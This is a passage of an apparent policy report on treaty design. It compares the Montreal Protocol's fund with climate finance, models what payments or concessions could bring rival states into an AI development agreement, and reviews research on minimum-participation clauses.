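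An Executive Committee, with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones, decides which projects to finance. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set the payments alone. For large programs, the committee usually releases the money in installments as a country shows that it has met its targets.

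By July 2007 contributions had reached $2.27 billion, according to Barrett, and they have since passed $4 billion. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the fund's committee has approved first-stage plans for cutting HFCs in 91 countries, at a cost of $174.5 million. It also reports that the fund is helping 127 countries find and dispose of unwanted stocks of controlled chemicals.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol agree on a new budget every three years. In *Decision XXXVII/6*, they asked their expert panel to estimate how much developing countries would need for 2027–2029. By November 2026, the panel's estimate was between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, allAfrica reported. The estimate gives both sides a figure to negotiate from, which the students with open offers did not have.

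But governments do not have to accept the experts' figure. At their November meeting in Kigali they approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate and roughly 30 percent below the previous budget of almost $1 billion, which IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* described as the largest ever. The parties normally decide by consensus, so a few large donors can hold the total down. In July 2026, a draft report by UNEP, the UN's environment program, noted that a vote on one committee's membership would be the parties' first failure to reach consensus in the protocol's 40-year history.

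Contributions under the Montreal Protocol have not always arrived on time, and Finus wrote in 2004 that the backlog was large. Former Soviet states, whose economies had collapsed after they joined as developed countries, owed much of it. The protocol has no serious penalty for failing to pay, so assessing each state's share makes unpaid debts visible but does not guarantee payment.

### Why has climate money been less reliable?

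At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, developed countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The money could come from public or private sources, as grants or loans. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, counted $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022. By that count, the countries met their target two years late.

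Even these totals are open to dispute, because the OECD counts loans at full value even though recipients must repay them. Loans made up about two-thirds of the public money in 2022. The charity Oxfam, which counted only the benefit to the recipient, put the real value of that year's support at no more than $35 billion.

The promise also did not specify how much each country owed, so when the total fell short in 2020, any donor could say that the others should have given more. Barrett saw a similar problem in the 1988 Toronto target for global emissions, arguing that making everyone responsible for a target leaves no one responsible for meeting it.

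The Green Climate Fund, which governments created in 2010, collects part of this money. Each donor decides how much to pledge. The first round, in 2014, raised $10.3 billion in pledges, including $3 billion from the United States. The Obama administration delivered $1 billion before President Trump stopped the payments in 2017. The Biden administration paid another $1 billion in 2023 and pledged $3 billion more for the next round. In 2025, Trump canceled the unpaid $4 billion of the $6 billion the United States had pledged. The United States gave up its seat on the fund's board in January 2026, the month it left the Paris Agreement for the second time.

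| | Multilateral Fund | Green Climate Fund | $100 billion promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes what | Shares follow the UN scale | Each donor chooses its pledge | Developed countries together, with no shares |
| What the money is for | Agreed extra cost of meeting treaty limits | Projects that cut emissions or help countries adapt | Almost any climate project |
| What recipients owe in return | Binding cuts in production and consumption | No binding limit on emissions | No binding limit on emissions |

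Voluntary pledges sometimes do bring in the promised money. In the Green Climate Fund's first round, one country accounted for almost all of the shortfall, and the other governments delivered nearly everything they had promised. The makeup of the board does not explain the difference, because the Green Climate Fund also divides its seats equally between developed and developing countries.

During Trump's first term, the United States stopped paying into the Green Climate Fund, but Congress kept approving money for the Multilateral Fund. The United States pays at most 22 percent of the Multilateral Fund's budget, or about $51 million a year under the new budget. Biden's last pledge to the Green Climate Fund would have cost about $750 million a year over four years. The smaller sum attracted less opposition, and some of the money went to buyers of substitutes made by American companies.

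The United States also had more to gain from the ozone fund. Its environmental agency had estimated that the Montreal limits would bring Americans trillions of dollars in benefits, while the fund has cost all donors combined a few billion over more than thirty years. This resembles the example in which one state suffers far more than the others and can afford to pay them all. Poor countries need much larger sums for climate change, and many donor governments are less sure what they would get back.

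Even strong rules don't protect a fund from tighter donor budgets. The Global Environment Facility, which finances projects under several environmental treaties, had raised close to $4.4 billion in its latest round, compared with about $5.3 billion four years earlier, according to GEF's *UN Biodiversity Conference gets finance boost for action on nature*. The Multilateral Fund's smaller budget for 2027–2029 may therefore reflect donors' finances as much as their view of the ozone treaty. The fur seal treaty largely avoided this problem after the first advance, because the owners paid out of each year's harvest and didn't need a new vote on foreign aid.

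The Montreal Protocol gives developing countries some protection if funding runs short. Since its 1990 amendments, it has recognized that their ability to meet its limits on ozone-depleting substances depends on financial help. A developing country that has done what it can may notify the Ozone Secretariat that it cannot comply because the help was inadequate. The parties must then decide how to respond, and in the meantime they may not begin non-compliance proceedings against the country over that failure. Donors that underpay therefore risk losing the cuts they wanted to fund. Recipients of climate money lack this leverage because the Paris Agreement sets no binding limits on their emissions.

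## Who could pay whom in an AI agreement?

In the fur seal treaty, the states that owned the islands paid the states that had only ships. In an AI agreement, it would be less obvious who should pay whom. A leading state could pay its rival not to catch up, the rival could make concessions so that the leader slows down, or the two could jointly pay other countries to join and admit inspectors. Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI often fail to distinguish these arrangements, although a payment that suits one purpose can undermine another. For example, giving a rival advanced chips might persuade it to sign, but would also help it catch up.

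Which rival has to pay the other depends on what the agreement does to the existing lead. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, a frontrunner far enough ahead pauses willingly because it will probably still win, and the laggard needs a reward. Under a halt that keeps the current balance of power, the leader needs the reward because it gives up a race it would probably have won.

### What would make the leader stop?

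In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) analyze the leader's choice and propose fitting AI chips with tamper-resistant processors that could report or restrict what the chips do, so that rivals could check on each other.

In one model, two states each get a payoff of 1 if both keep to an agreement that preserves the balance of power. If the agreement breaks down, they race. The winner gets W, which is more than 1, and the loser gets nothing, but with probability p the race ends in catastrophe and both get nothing. A state with a chance q of winning therefore has an expected payoff of W × (1 − p) × q from racing, and it should cooperate if that is less than 1.

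Aarne and Petrie give an example with W at 1.5 and the risk, p, at 10 percent. They write that W might be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and near 1 for a state that mainly wanted to keep what it had. For p, they start from researchers' median forecast of at least 5 percent for an outcome as bad as extinction, and assume that the danger would be greater without international coordination. With these values, a state should race only if its chance of winning is above 74 percent.

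For a state already inside the agreement, the chance of winning depends mainly on how long it could cheat before the other noticed. For a state deciding whether to join, it also depends on how far ahead that state already is. Aarne and Petrie write that a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join, given plausible values for W and p. But with their example values, W = 1.5 and p = 10 percent, the leader would do slightly better by staying out, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08 and the agreement is worth 1. The leader would join without concessions if p were above about 17 percent, or if W were below about 1.39. Otherwise, as they suggest, the laggard could offer concessions, which here would have to raise the agreement's value to the leader by more than 0.08.

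The laggard has good reason to offer concessions. With a 20 percent chance of winning, it expects only 0.27 from racing, so it could give up as much as 0.73 of its payoff of 1 and be no worse off. The table extends the calculation to other values, assuming that the leader gains as much from a concession as the laggard gives up.

| Value of winning (W) | Risk of catastrophe (p) | Leader's payoff from racing | Concession the leader needs | Most the laggard would give |
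|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | None | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.44 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 10% | 2.16 | 1.16 | 0.46 |

In the last row, the laggard cannot offer enough. The race is worth 2.7 to the two states together, while the agreement is worth only 2. At the other extreme, even a leader certain to win would stop without concessions if p were above 1 − 1/W, which is one-third when W is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/W, or two-thirds, but that does not follow from their formula.)

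These figures make a deal look easier than it would be, because in the model, losing to a rival is no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3, the leader would need a concession of about 0.13, and the laggard would give at most 0.51.

A single payment would not be enough either. Once the leader had collected it, racing would again be worth 1.08, compared with 1 for staying in the agreement. The laggard would have to keep making concessions for as long as the leader kept its lead. China could offer a dependable supply of rare earths, for example, and cut it off if the United States resumed development. It could also accept more intrusive inspections than the United States does, or limits that let the United States keep more computing power. Unequal limits would cost China no money, but the treaty would formally put it in second place.

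### What would make the follower stay behind?

Payments from the leading state are usually called benefit sharing. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) use the term for any effort to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits. Much of their report is about helping poorer countries, but they also argue that a state has less reason to race if losing would harm it less.

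The model of Roussel and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the frontrunner would have to share to make pausing the laggard's better choice. In their Subversion example, the laggard races to raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, because it expects nothing if the frontrunner wins. It would do better to pause if it could count on getting more than about a third of the value of a safe win when the frontrunner wins. The model leaves out what the frontrunner loses by giving this share away, so it cannot show whether the frontrunner would agree.

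The laggard would also have to believe the promise. It would give up its own program now for a share that the winner would hand over later, when the winner might be too powerful for anyone to enforce the promise. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use such offers, considers a case in which Washington asks China to stop its most advanced development. China might fear that the United States would keep sole control of the technology and leave China with little, and it might even attack American data centers before that could happen.

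The essay distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefits such as foreign aid or a new medicine barely change the balance of power between the two states. The essay argues that before a rival gives up a major AI program, it may demand something that does shift that balance, such as military technology or a say in how the leader uses its best models. The distinction is blurry because a large enough payment also gives the recipient power if the giver cannot take it back.

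The leader could make its promise more believable by paying in installments or by putting valuable assets in escrow, where a third party would hold them until both sides had done what they promised. China could also halt its program without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the payments stopped. But *Sharing the AI Windfall* concedes that these measures may fail as the leader approaches a decisive advantage, because losing what it had pledged might no longer deter it from breaking the agreement.

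Paying early is also risky, so the form of the payment matters as much as its size. Dennis and colleagues cite work by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe suggesting that some forms of sharing could intensify a race. If the leader shares technology that narrows the gap, a laggard that had no hope of winning may decide it now has a chance.

### Money, computing power, models or a seat at the table

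| What the recipient gets | Could it strengthen a rival? | Can the giver stop it after a breach? | Can the recipient copy or resell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, because it can pay for chips and researchers | Only future installments | No |
| Delivered chips | Yes | Not without a remote lock | It can resell them |
| Cloud computing | Yes, if the recipient can train models on it | Yes | It can pass access to others |
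| Online access to a model | Somewhat, by helping its researchers | Yes | It can train its own model on the answers |
| Model weights | Yes | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| A place in a joint project | Yes, through what its staff learn | Only future participation | It can reuse what it has learned |

Money is the most flexible form of help, so recipients may value it more than other help worth the same amount. Dennis and colleagues describe several ways to raise it. Governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, but companies can weaken such promises when the sums become large. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which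 capped what investors could earn and gave the excess to a nonprofit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investment.

A public body could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. A rival might prefer this to aid, because it would then profit from the leader's success. If a neutral trustee held the shares, it could withhold the dividends after a breach.

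Computing power is more useful to a rival and more dangerous to hand over. Cloud access is safer than delivered chips because the provider can reduce it or end it. Aarne and Petrie propose processors that would allow some of the same control over physical chips. The rules on each chip would expire after a set period, and the chip would lock unless designated governments signed new rules. But a government that could refuse to sign could demand favors from the others in return for its signature.

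Aarne and Petrie consider letting a single government extend the old rules, but that would let a state secretly keep using them after agreeing to stricter ones. They also suggest that a chip with expired rules could fall back on basic settings that allow most everyday uses but block frontier research. A member could then cut off the training runs of a state that cheats without shutting down its hospitals' computers. Aarne and Petrie expect this fallback to be very difficult to build into early versions.

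The provider has more ways to limit what it shares when it offers access to models. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering models one to three generations behind the best, or narrow models for tasks such as health care. The provider could also monitor requests, slow the model down or end access altogether. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their services in China or Russia, so official access would be a new benefit for either country. But revoking access would not undo any distillation that had already happened.

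For many other countries, the offer would be worth less than it seems. Dennis and colleagues point out that most of the world can already download free models close to the frontier. Cost is still a barrier for some. They estimate that moderate use of one of Anthropic's models through the API cost about $18 a month in early 2025, equal to 9 percent of monthly income per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. A cheaper subscription would not help the third or so of the world's people who lack reliable internet access.

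A place in a joint project could mean helping to design safety tests, sending researchers to a shared laboratory or voting on which models to build. A vote is better than a promise of future benefits because its holder does not have to trust the leader's generosity. Aarne and Petrie discuss going further and giving each major power a veto over renewing the rules on everyone's chips, so that frontier development could continue only with the consent of all of them. This would work only as long as nobody could bypass the restrictions, because a state that did could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

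The ability to withdraw a payment protects the giver but worries the recipient. Dennis and colleagues note that a country that came to rely on foreign AI could end up more vulnerable than before if the supplier cut it off. They also warn that suppliers could attach unrelated demands. A recipient would have less to fear if no one could stop the payments until an independent body found a breach.

### What could a fund cover?

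Countries with no leading AI laboratory would give up much less than the United States or China, so they should need less in return for joining. They might have to register their chips, admit inspectors and stop smugglers. Dennis and colleagues suggest that members could in return give these countries access to AI if they accept safety rules, and cite Cullen O'Keefe's comparison with Atoms for Peace, the American program that spread civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. The nuclear precedent also shows the risk of providing something that the supplier cannot take back. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

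A fund like the Montreal Protocol's could pay for much of the verification, because many of the incremental costs would be invoiced. Aarne and Petrie imagine security hardware that adds 5 percent to the cost of an AI chip, or 10 percent if rival blocs each install a processor to check the other's. An H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, so 10 percent would add about $3,100 per chip, or $31 million for a data center with 10,000 chips. The fund could also pay for chip registries, inspectors and the testing of finished chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly examining one in every thousand chips, which would give a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips.

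Some safety work would benefit the recipient directly. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarizes findings from the UN's scientific panel on AI, notes that users can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages that have little data. A country that builds tests with native speakers can find these weaknesses and learn whether the model is useful to its people. A fund could pay for the tests and require the country to share the results.

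Joint safety research is a harder case because, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns, it can also make models more capable or help one rival more than the other. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that some safety advances give little competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The fund would need to choose projects that add a lot of safety but give little competitive edge.

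The idea of incremental cost does not work for forgone power, because a committee cannot check what a government thinks superintelligence would be worth the way it can check what a refrigerator factory paid for its machines. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the leader needs 0.08 to join, but that figure depends entirely on its own beliefs about the value of winning, the risk of catastrophe and its chance of coming first. If it said that winning was worth 2 instead of 1.5, it could ask for 0.44.

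Paying states to forgo power would also invite false claims. A state with no real prospect of building frontier AI could announce a program so that others would pay it to stop. An AI fund would therefore need a cutoff date, like the one the Multilateral Fund set for new factories. Narrow models for medicine or farming could replace some of the income a state gave up, but not the military advantage.

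The members would then have to decide how to split the cost. The Montreal Protocol treats China as a developing country and pays for projects there. The United States would be very unlikely to accept that arrangement in a treaty meant to bind the two countries as equals. Charging states based on their AI computing power would put most of the cost on those that create most of the risk, but it would also give every government a reason to hide the chips that inspectors need to count. A charge on new chips would be harder to avoid because few companies make them, though most of the money would pass through American and Taiwanese firms.

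The United States and China would also have to set the same conditions. If they ran separate programs, a country that found one side's safety rules too strict could take help from the other. Dennis and colleagues observe that both powers already see benefit sharing as a way to gain partners, which gives each a reason to ask less of recipients.

### What have governments offered so far?

The United Nations has concentrated on helping countries use AI. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments asked the secretary-general for "innovative voluntary financing options" (UN, *Objective 5.9*). Voluntary financing excludes assessed contributions like those that support the Multilateral Fund. The resulting report (UN, 2025) sorts countries into five levels of AI capacity and recommends matching the type of finance to the level. Countries at the lowest level would start with aid or charitable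 funding for basic computing power, data and skills. In 2024, 59 percent of member states and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the target for a global AI fund was $3 billion, which he described as less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News (2026). The target is more than four times what governments approved for the Multilateral Fund's next three years. UN India reported that the money would go toward skills, data and affordable computing power. The fund was still a proposal in July, when Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for it, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

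Neither the request for voluntary finance nor the $3 billion proposal makes funding conditional on limits on frontier AI, though the advisory body that first recommended a fund hoped it would encourage cooperation and compatible national rules. Guterres has also called for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify their risks, most recently in the Security Council on November 24 (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). If governments agreed on such baselines, a fund could require recipients to meet them. The United States is unlikely to help soon. In September, Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

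China has turned its proposal for an international AI body into a treaty organization. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

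RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists both safety and wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's stated aims. But the safety aim does not oblige members to limit model training or admit inspectors. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that, the day after the signing, Xi promised 5,000 places in AI training for people from developing countries over the next five years. The offer may win China friends, but it is far too small to compensate any state for a costly restriction.

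Africa has its own development program, the AI 10 Billion Initiative. The African Development Bank and the UN's development agency launched it in Nairobi in February 2026 and met in October to move it "from launch to delivery", according to UNDP (2026). The bank makes an economic case for the initiative: it projects that widespread use of AI could add up to $1 trillion to the continent's economy.

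American offers have also served other purposes. In 2024 the Biden administration announced a partnership that pledged $100 million to expand access to AI and related skills in developing countries. The US export credit bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, authorized nearly $8 million for purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. More recently, Washington relaxed its chip restrictions on the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Washington can therefore use chips as a reward, though in this case it was rewarding help in a war.

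## How do minimum-participation clauses work?

Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty binds no state until enough states have ratified it. Without the clause, the first members risk bearing the costs alone, even if a trade penalty or a payment can make membership worthwhile once enough states have joined. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, cite a survey that found that nearly all environmental treaties have such a clause.

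### Signing without going first

When the five states link their treaty to trade, and free trade is worth 3 per partner, each state gets 17 with no treaty and 22 if all five join. But a state that joined alone would get only 2, so each has good reason to wait for the others.

With a minimum-participation clause, the treaty in this example binds nobody until four states have ratified. If a state ratifies and fewer than three others do, the treaty does not take effect and the state keeps its payoff of 17. If exactly three others ratify, it gets 17 as a member, the same as with no treaty. If all four others ratify, it gets 22 by joining and 13 by staying out. Ratifying can therefore no longer leave it worse off than staying out. The multilateral rule in Barrett and Dannenberg's trade experiment protected players in the same way.

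| States needed | Each member gets if exactly that many join | Each state gets with no treaty | Would an outsider then join? | Can one refusal stop the treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 17 | No | No |
| 3 | 12 | 17 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 17 | 17 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 22 | 17 | – | Yes |

Four is the best threshold here because it sits at the tipping point, so four members are enough to bring in the fifth.

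With a threshold of three, the treaty could take effect while each member got 12 instead of 17. Each outsider would gain by joining, but each member would gain by leaving, so the treaty might grow to five or collapse. A threshold of five avoids that risk, but it lets any state block the treaty by refusing to join. The other four would each miss a gain of 5, so the last state could demand up to 20 in total for its signature. If only four are needed, a lone holdout has no such power, because the others would go ahead and the holdout's payoff would fall from 17 to 13.

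A treaty without trade penalties has no tipping point beyond which outsiders gain by joining. In the original pollution example, outsiders always do better by staying out, so membership stops at the minimum the clause sets. If the treaty needs four members, the fifth state gets a payoff of 13 as a free rider. If it needs all five, each state gets 10 with the treaty and 5 without it, so each should join. The clause then legally establishes what Chander and Tulkens assumed in their more optimistic theory, that one state's absence ruins the treaty for everyone.

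But the other states may not stick to that rule. If one of the five refuses, the remaining four could drop the clause, restrain themselves anyway and get 8 each instead of 5. A state that expects this can refuse and get 13. The trade-linked treaty is less vulnerable to this tactic, because the last state wants to join once the others have joined.

The clause also stops protecting members once the treaty is in force. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force, unless its text provides otherwise. In the pollution example, a state could ratify, wait for the treaty to take effect and then leave, raising its payoff from 10 to 13.

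### Why would free riders agree to a threshold?

States negotiate the threshold themselves, and a state that hopes to free ride has no obvious reason to accept a rule that makes free riding harder. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, by Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, examines this problem in a model where states agree on a threshold, each decides whether to join, and then they set their emissions. In the model, states choose a threshold that constrains them, so a treaty larger than the usual small coalition can form. Some states accept the threshold even though they don't intend to join.

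The payoffs in the pollution example show why. Suppose no state knows whether it will end up inside the treaty. A treaty of three gives 6 to each member and 11 to each outsider, an average of 8. The average rises to 9 with four members and 10 with five, so every state would vote for a threshold of five. A state that knew it would stay outside would still prefer a threshold of four to one of three, because the extra member's restraint would raise the outsider's payoff from 11 to 13. It would object only to a threshold of five, because it could then no longer free-ride.

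In a 2015 paper, Hans-Peter Weikard, Leo Wangler and Andreas Freytag extended this work to countries that differ from one another. When countries differ, a clause that only counts members can protect them badly. Suppose restraint still costs each of five states 5, but one large state's restraint is worth 4 to every state, while each small state's is worth 1. A clause requiring any four states could bring the treaty into force with four small members, each of which would give up 5 and get 4. The large state and two small ones would each get 6 for the 5 they gave up, but the treaty would not take effect with only three members.

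A clause could instead weight each state by the share it supplies of the total benefit from full restraint. The large state supplies half of that benefit and each small state an eighth. A threshold of 75 percent would let the large state start the treaty with two small ones. The four small states together supply only 50 percent, so the clause would stop them from starting the treaty at a loss, but it would also give the large state a veto.

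### Do people choose thresholds that work?

In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) let 72 participants set their own thresholds. They played 20 rounds in fixed groups of six. In each round, a participant could keep 10 units of money or give them up so that everyone in the group received about 4.5. In half of the groups, every contribution brought this benefit, so the best agreement included all six participants. In the others, only the first three contributions did, so the best agreement had three members and three free riders.

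Participants had a minute to vote for a threshold between one and six, and could see how the others were voting and change their votes. The most popular number became the threshold. They then had another minute to join or refuse, with a running count of the others' decisions, so each could see when one more refusal would make the agreement fail. If enough people joined, the computer made the members contribute.

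| | Best agreement has six members | Best agreement has three members |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the best threshold | 61% | 43% |
| Rounds in which the group adopted it | 86 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
| Agreements that formed under it | 82 of 86 | 28 of 59 |
| Rounds with an agreement of any size | 102 of 120 | 57 of 120 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

Participants earned something even when no agreement formed, so the gap in earnings understates the difference in what groups gained by cooperating. Groups that needed all six members to join captured about 80 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with about 32 percent for groups that needed three.

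Groups that needed three members did worse than the others, though they should have done equally well if participants had cared only about money. Participants who could see that the agreement depended on them often refused to join. Of the 31 failures under a threshold of three, 18 occurred because someone who had voted for that threshold blocked the agreement. In the version with identical payoffs, joining would have raised the blocker's earnings from 10 to 13.5, but each free rider would have received 23.5. McEvoy and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of inequality. In these rounds, a quarter of the groups' votes produced a threshold of six, which wasted three contributions but left nobody free riding.

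The evidence comes from only twelve groups, so a few stubborn players could have affected many rounds. But a later experiment supports the explanation. In *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, McEvoy and Stranlund (2016) varied how much better free riders did than members, and fewer agreements formed as the difference grew. Requiring more members without changing that difference did not make agreements more likely, even though it left fewer free riders.

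A threshold below full membership also rewards states for refusing early. If three of six must join, the first three to refuse can free ride, and the other three must then join or lose the agreement. In *Not It*, McEvoy studied this race to opt out and found that people opted out faster when the gain from free riding was larger.

Gerber and colleagues tested whether a lower participation threshold would at least produce more agreements. They put 196 students at the University of Hamburg in groups of four for ten rounds. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 to each student in the group. Students who joined an agreement had to contribute all their tokens. Each student would earn 32 if all four joined and 20 if nobody contributed. If three joined, each member would earn 24, and an outsider who contributed nothing would earn 44.

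| Threshold | Rounds with an agreement | Rounds with all four inside | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 57% | 57% | 13.6 |
| Three | 44% | 9% | 9.3 |
| Four, then three if that fails | 53% | 35% | 12.4 |

The differences in how often agreements formed could be due to chance, but contributions were clearly lower when only three of the four members had to join. Students were also less willing to join under that rule. Giving groups a second chance to form a smaller agreement did not help overall. Groups that had just failed to get all four members formed three-member agreements less often than groups that had needed only three from the start.

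Even the rule requiring all four students to join failed in 43 percent of rounds, although no student could lose money by joining. Gerber and colleagues point out that when too few others join, the clause makes a state's choice harmless but also pointless. If all states expect the others to refuse, none has a reason to join.

These groups had a fixed agreement to accept or reject. In negotiations, a state with a veto can also use it to demand better terms. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, had groups of four bargain over how much each person would contribute. Under one set of rules, every participant had to accept the same list of contributions, and only 43 percent of negotiations succeeded. Many lists would have benefited the group, but each person preferred one in which the others contributed more.

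Under another set of rules, each participant proposed one minimum contribution for everybody, and the lowest proposal became binding. Commitments then averaged 73 percent of the best level for the group, compared with 33 percent when participants had to agree on the list. Requiring everyone to join is therefore much less risky when the terms are simple and settled than when each state can still bargain over its own share.

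### Counting states, emissions or names

Negotiators have used all three kinds of threshold, as well as combinations such as the Montreal Protocol's count of states and share of consumption.

| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 states | 2017 | 2021 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrialized countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 1998 | 2005 |
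| Paris Agreement | 55 states with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 2016 | 2016 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 1968 | 1970 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | 1996 | Not in force |

A threshold based only on the number of states is the easiest to reach, but it can be met without the states that matter. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, for example, entered into force without any nuclear-armed states as parties.

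The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrialized countries that accounted for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The number of states was easy to reach, and the protocol had 55 ratifications by May 2002. The emissions share was much harder because the United States accounted for 36.1 percent and Russia for 17.4 percent. While the United States was expected to join, Russia could not block the treaty alone. After President Bush rejected it in 2001, the remaining countries accounted for 63.9 percent, and without Russia they could reach only 46.5 percent.

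The American refusal also strengthened Japan and Canada. Neither could block the treaty alone, but together they accounted for 11.8 percent, enough to bring the others below 55 percent. This helps explain why they won generous credit for their forests before they ratified. Russia won a similar concession at a conference in Marrakech in November 2001, where governments raised the limit on its annual forest credits from 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon. Since Russia already had allowances to spare, the change mainly gave it more to sell. It then waited three years to ratify, and by then it also had the European Union's backing to join the World Trade Organization.

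Russia ratified in November 2004, and Kyoto took effect in February 2005. By the end of 2002, the industrialized countries that had ratified accounted for roughly 44 percent of all industrialized countries' emissions. A threshold of 40 percent would have let the treaty take effect without Russia, and without concessions to get it to ratify. But it would also have made it easier for the treaty to start with few of the large emitters, which the clause was meant to prevent.

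The Paris Agreement used the same thresholds, 55 states and 55 percent, but measured the percentage against global emissions. No country could block it alone, since even China, the largest emitter, accounted for only about 20 percent. China and the United States joined together on September 3, 2016, and the European Union's ratification on October 5 raised the total above 55 percent. The agreement took effect on November 4, less than eleven months after governments adopted it.

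Governments hurried to bring the Paris Agreement into force partly because of the American presidential election, which came four days after it took effect. Once it was in force, no member could give notice of withdrawal for three years, and leaving took a further year. Paris was also much easier to accept than Kyoto because, as Schmidt and Ockenfels note, each country chose its own commitment. The same threshold can thus take seven years or a few months to reach, depending largely on what the treaty demands.

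Naming the states that must join before a treaty takes effect gives members the strongest assurance about who will be bound, but it also gives each named state a veto. The Non-Proliferation Treaty named only three of the five countries that then had nuclear weapons. France and China did not join until 1992, so the treaty would have taken effect 22 years later if it had required all five.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states listed in it have ratified it. The negotiators listed states that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors, including India, which had said before the treaty was adopted that it would not sign. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, which left nine of the 44 outside: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North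 Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. More than 170 other states have ratified the treaty, but it still cannot take effect. An organization in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear explosions, but nobody can demand an inspection of a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

### Can a clause make an unwilling state join?

*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) presents minimum-participation clauses as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. Such a clause helps a state that would like the treaty if enough others joined, but not one that would rather have no treaty at all.

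Suppose one of the five states in the pollution example would give up 12 instead of 5 by restraining itself. It gets 12 with no treaty and 10 if everyone joins, so it would not join at any threshold. If the clause required all five states to join, this state could block the treaty. The other four would each gain 5 from the full treaty, so they could pay it slightly more than the 2 it would lose. But a state that wanted the treaty could pretend to be unwilling in order to collect the payment, and the clause would give it the power to do so.

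The test ban treaty shows that rival states may stay out even when a clause protects them from being bound first. Pakistan has long tied its position to India's. Under the clause, it could ratify now and would not have to comply with the treaty until India had ratified too. China could likewise ratify without being fully bound before the United States. Neither has ratified. One reason may be that the Vienna Convention expects states that have signed or ratified a treaty not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect. Ratifying early would also give up bargaining leverage.

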